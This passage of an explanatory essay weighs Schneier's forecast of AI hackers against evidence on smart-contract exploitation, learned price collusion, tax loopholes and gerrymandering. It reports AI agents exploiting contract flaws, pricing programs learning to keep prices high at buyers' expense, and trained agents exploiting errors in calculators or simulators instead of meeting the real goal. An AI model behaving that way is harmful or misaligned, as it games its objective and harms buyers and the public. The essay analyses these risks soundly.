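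Evidence from real thefts is harder to interpret. According to Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026), the security company CertiK counted 344 incidents and more than $1.3 billion in losses in the first half of 2026, but one of its investigators said it is hard to prove that an attacker used AI. As indirect evidence, she noted that attackers had exploited code flaws in 73 contracts at least a year old, compared with 45 in all of 2025, as one would expect if searching old code had become easier. However, another company, Hacken, attributed about 88% of the money stolen in the second quarter to compromised keys, signers and infrastructure. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the number of incidents set a half-year record, while losses from exploits of blockchain-based financial services were 74% below their 2022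 peak. AI may be helping attackers rob more small targets, but it has not yet caused record losses.

Many smart contracts can't be changed, so their defenders often can't patch them. In *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), only 153 of 541 exploited contracts had a mechanism for replacing their code. Even where a patch was possible, the agent with the best exploitation score produced a working one in only 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases, but they also let legitimate transactions through in only 1.1%.

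These results support Schneier's forecast only in part. The agents found hacks in a financial system, as he expected, but the flaws were programming mistakes. He had imagined an AI that combined laws, regulations and market data to find new ways of making money legally.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Shops and traders also use learning programs, and here the loophole can lie in the rules of competition. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put several pricing programs into a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price in each situation. After every round the program updates its estimate:

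new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future profit counts.

The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones. Calvano and colleagues found the same result when they changed the number of sellers, gave them different costs, or added uncertainty.

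A made-up example shows why the punishment works. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a day at high prices and 5 at low prices. A shop that undercuts the other earns 15 for one day, a gain of 5. If three days of low prices follow, it loses 5 on each of them. With δ at 0.9, those losses are worth

5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≈ 12.2,

so undercutting doesn't pay. With δ at 0.3, they are worth only about 2.1, and it does. A program doesn't need to know what a cartel is to learn this, because the lower profits after a price cut reduce its estimate for cutting prices.

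Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found something similar in simulated financial markets. Their programs traded on private information about what an asset was worth. If several traders buy heavily, the price quickly rises to match the information and they earn little. They earn more if they all buy less, and the programs learned to do so. An earlier version of the paper describes two ways this happens.

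One mechanism resembles the price war between the shops. When a price movement suggests that one program has traded too aggressively, the others punish it by doing the same. This works only when there is little random trading to hide aggressive trades. The other mechanism is a bias in learning. Suppose aggressive trading earns either 13 or −7 with equal probability, an average of 3, while cautious trading always earns 2. A program that tries aggressive trading once and loses 7 may never try it again, even though it earns more on average. If all the programs learn this way, they can end up trading cautiously without any threat of punishment.

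Dou and colleagues call this collusion "without agreement, communication, or intent". In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects that collusion requires a secret agreement. He is right about ordinary usage, and the point matters legally because competition law is largely aimed at agreements between sellers, and investigators who searched the companies' emails for a plan would find nothing.

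But a hack doesn't require an agreement. The pricing programs followed the market's rules but defeated the purpose of competition, at buyers' expense. A harder objection is that people do this too. Two petrol stations on the same road can keep prices high by watching each other's signs, which is usually legal. If we call that lawful ingenuity when the owners do it, it is hard to call it a hack when software does. The label also depends on whether people later accept the practice. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* gives dunking in basketball and bank certificates of deposit as examples of hacks that became accepted. High prices are less likely to be accepted, since buyers get nothing in return.

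Both studies used simulations. A real shop can't charge bad prices for years while its software learns, and its rivals may change their methods in the meantime. The simulations show that learning programs can reach high prices without anyone planning it, but they don't measure how much this raises the prices customers pay today.

### Why tax law gives slow feedback

Tax law is less formal than a smart contract but more formal than an ordinary social rule. Much of it is arithmetic, and the goal of paying less is easy to state. It is also long enough to contain many overlooked cases. Schneier puts US tax law at about 2,600 pages, or 70,000 with regulations and rulings, and cites an estimate that American companies avoided almost $200 billion in US tax in 2017.

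An agent can calculate within seconds how much tax a company would owe under a given reading of the law, but not whether a court would accept that reading. If engineers trained an agent against a tax calculator, the agent could find mistakes in the calculator instead of loopholes in the law, just as simulated creatures exploited errors in their simulators. Its best scheme might depend on a deduction that the programmer forgot to limit, and a person who used that scheme would still owe the tax.

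A smart-contract exploit is confirmed when it moves money. A language model can propose hundreds of tax schemes that sound plausible, but an expert has to check each one first, and a judge may need to rule on it later. This makes it difficult to judge whether Schneier was right about tax, and the decade his prediction covers does not end until 2031.

### Courts that look at the purpose of a scheme

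A court can refuse to apply a rule to a scheme that meets every written requirement, whereas a server runs a malicious command it receives. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to take valuable shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it under the rules for corporate reorganisations, and dissolved it within days so that the shares passed to her. The US Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the reorganisation had no business purpose. Congress wrote a similar test into law in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from its tax effects, and must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

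Tests of purpose are a strong reason to doubt that AI could overwhelm tax law with loopholes. Unlike a software patch, which usually removes one flaw, such a test can defeat schemes that nobody has thought of yet. If an AI produced a thousand variations on Gregory's plan, a court might be able to reject most of them using one precedent. Smart contracts have no such protection built in. Their precise rules let an agent test its exploits and leave no room for a judge to stop the payment.

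However, a court can reject only the schemes that reach it. Suppose a scheme saves $1 million, the tax authority examines one user in ten, and courts reject 90% of the schemes they examine. The scheme then fails 9% of the time. If failure means paying the tax plus a 20% penalty, the expected gain before fees is

0.91 × $1,000,000 − 0.09 × $200,000 = $892,000.

A scheme that courts would almost always reject can therefore still be very profitable. If AI lets many more people use such schemes while the number of examiners stays the same, the share that gets examined falls.

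A test of purpose also works badly when the flaw is in how different countries' laws interact, as in the Double Irish scheme, because a court in one country can't rewrite another's laws. Ireland announced in 2014 that it would close the scheme, but let companies already using it continue until the end of 2020. A court can't easily strike down a benefit that a lobbyist persuaded the legislature to grant, either.

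Schneier replies that governments built these repairs for loopholes found at human speed. The American tax authority stopped the early payment of property taxes within days, but he doubts that any government could deal with hundreds or thousands of new loopholes at once. He seems right about flaws that need new legislation. The courts' general test covers schemes with no purpose except saving tax, so for those the number of examiners matters more than the number of loopholes.

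### Who would use the loopholes

Schneier expects AI hacking to benefit mainly those who already have power, because the people who pay for the systems choose what the systems look for. In the 2022 talk reported in *Why AIs Will Become Hackers*, he said that investment bankers, not his audience, would discover the tax hacks.

Almost anyone can now afford to search a smart contract for loopholes, since Xiao and colleagues paid an average of $1.22 to have GPT-5 examine one. Schneier mentions DoNotPay, a free service that helped people overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets. Contesting a ticket isn't a hack, because the rules were designed to allow it, but the service shows that automated legal work can help people who would never hire a lawyer.

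A loophole can cost money to use as well as to find, though. If a tax loophole saves 1% of a person's income but requires $20,000 worth of companies and paperwork, someone who earns $50,000 would save only $500 and lose money overall, while someone who earns $50 million would save $500,000. Free advice from an AI would do little to change this. Schneier's claim is therefore more convincing for tax than for smart contracts, where a thief needs little more than a computer and some starting money.

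The same tools could help the public if someone used them before a law took effect. Schneier suggests that a legislator, a newspaper or a watchdog group could have an AI search a draft tax bill for loopholes. Nobody can exploit a loophole in a bill that has not passed, so revealing one there is much safer than revealing an unpatched flaw in a program. But legislators would still have to agree to remove the loophole, and some may have wanted it there. Old laws would also remain exposed for years, as old software does.

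### Hacks of the legislative process

Schneier thought legislative hacks were far off, and to explain why, he asked whether an AI could independently discover gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. Part of that problem is easier than he suggests. Suppose 50 voters, 30 for party A and 20 for party B, are divided into five districts of ten. If three of the districts each have six B supporters, B wins three of the five seats with 40% of the vote. A program that can redraw the map and count seats using past results has exact rules, a clear goal and instant feedback, so it could find this arrangement by trial and error without any information about gerrymandering.

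Other legislative hacks depend on how people react. Hiding a clause in a bill works only if the other legislators miss it or decide it isn't worth fighting. An AI can draft the clause in seconds, but it can't repeat the vote a thousand times to see which wording passes.
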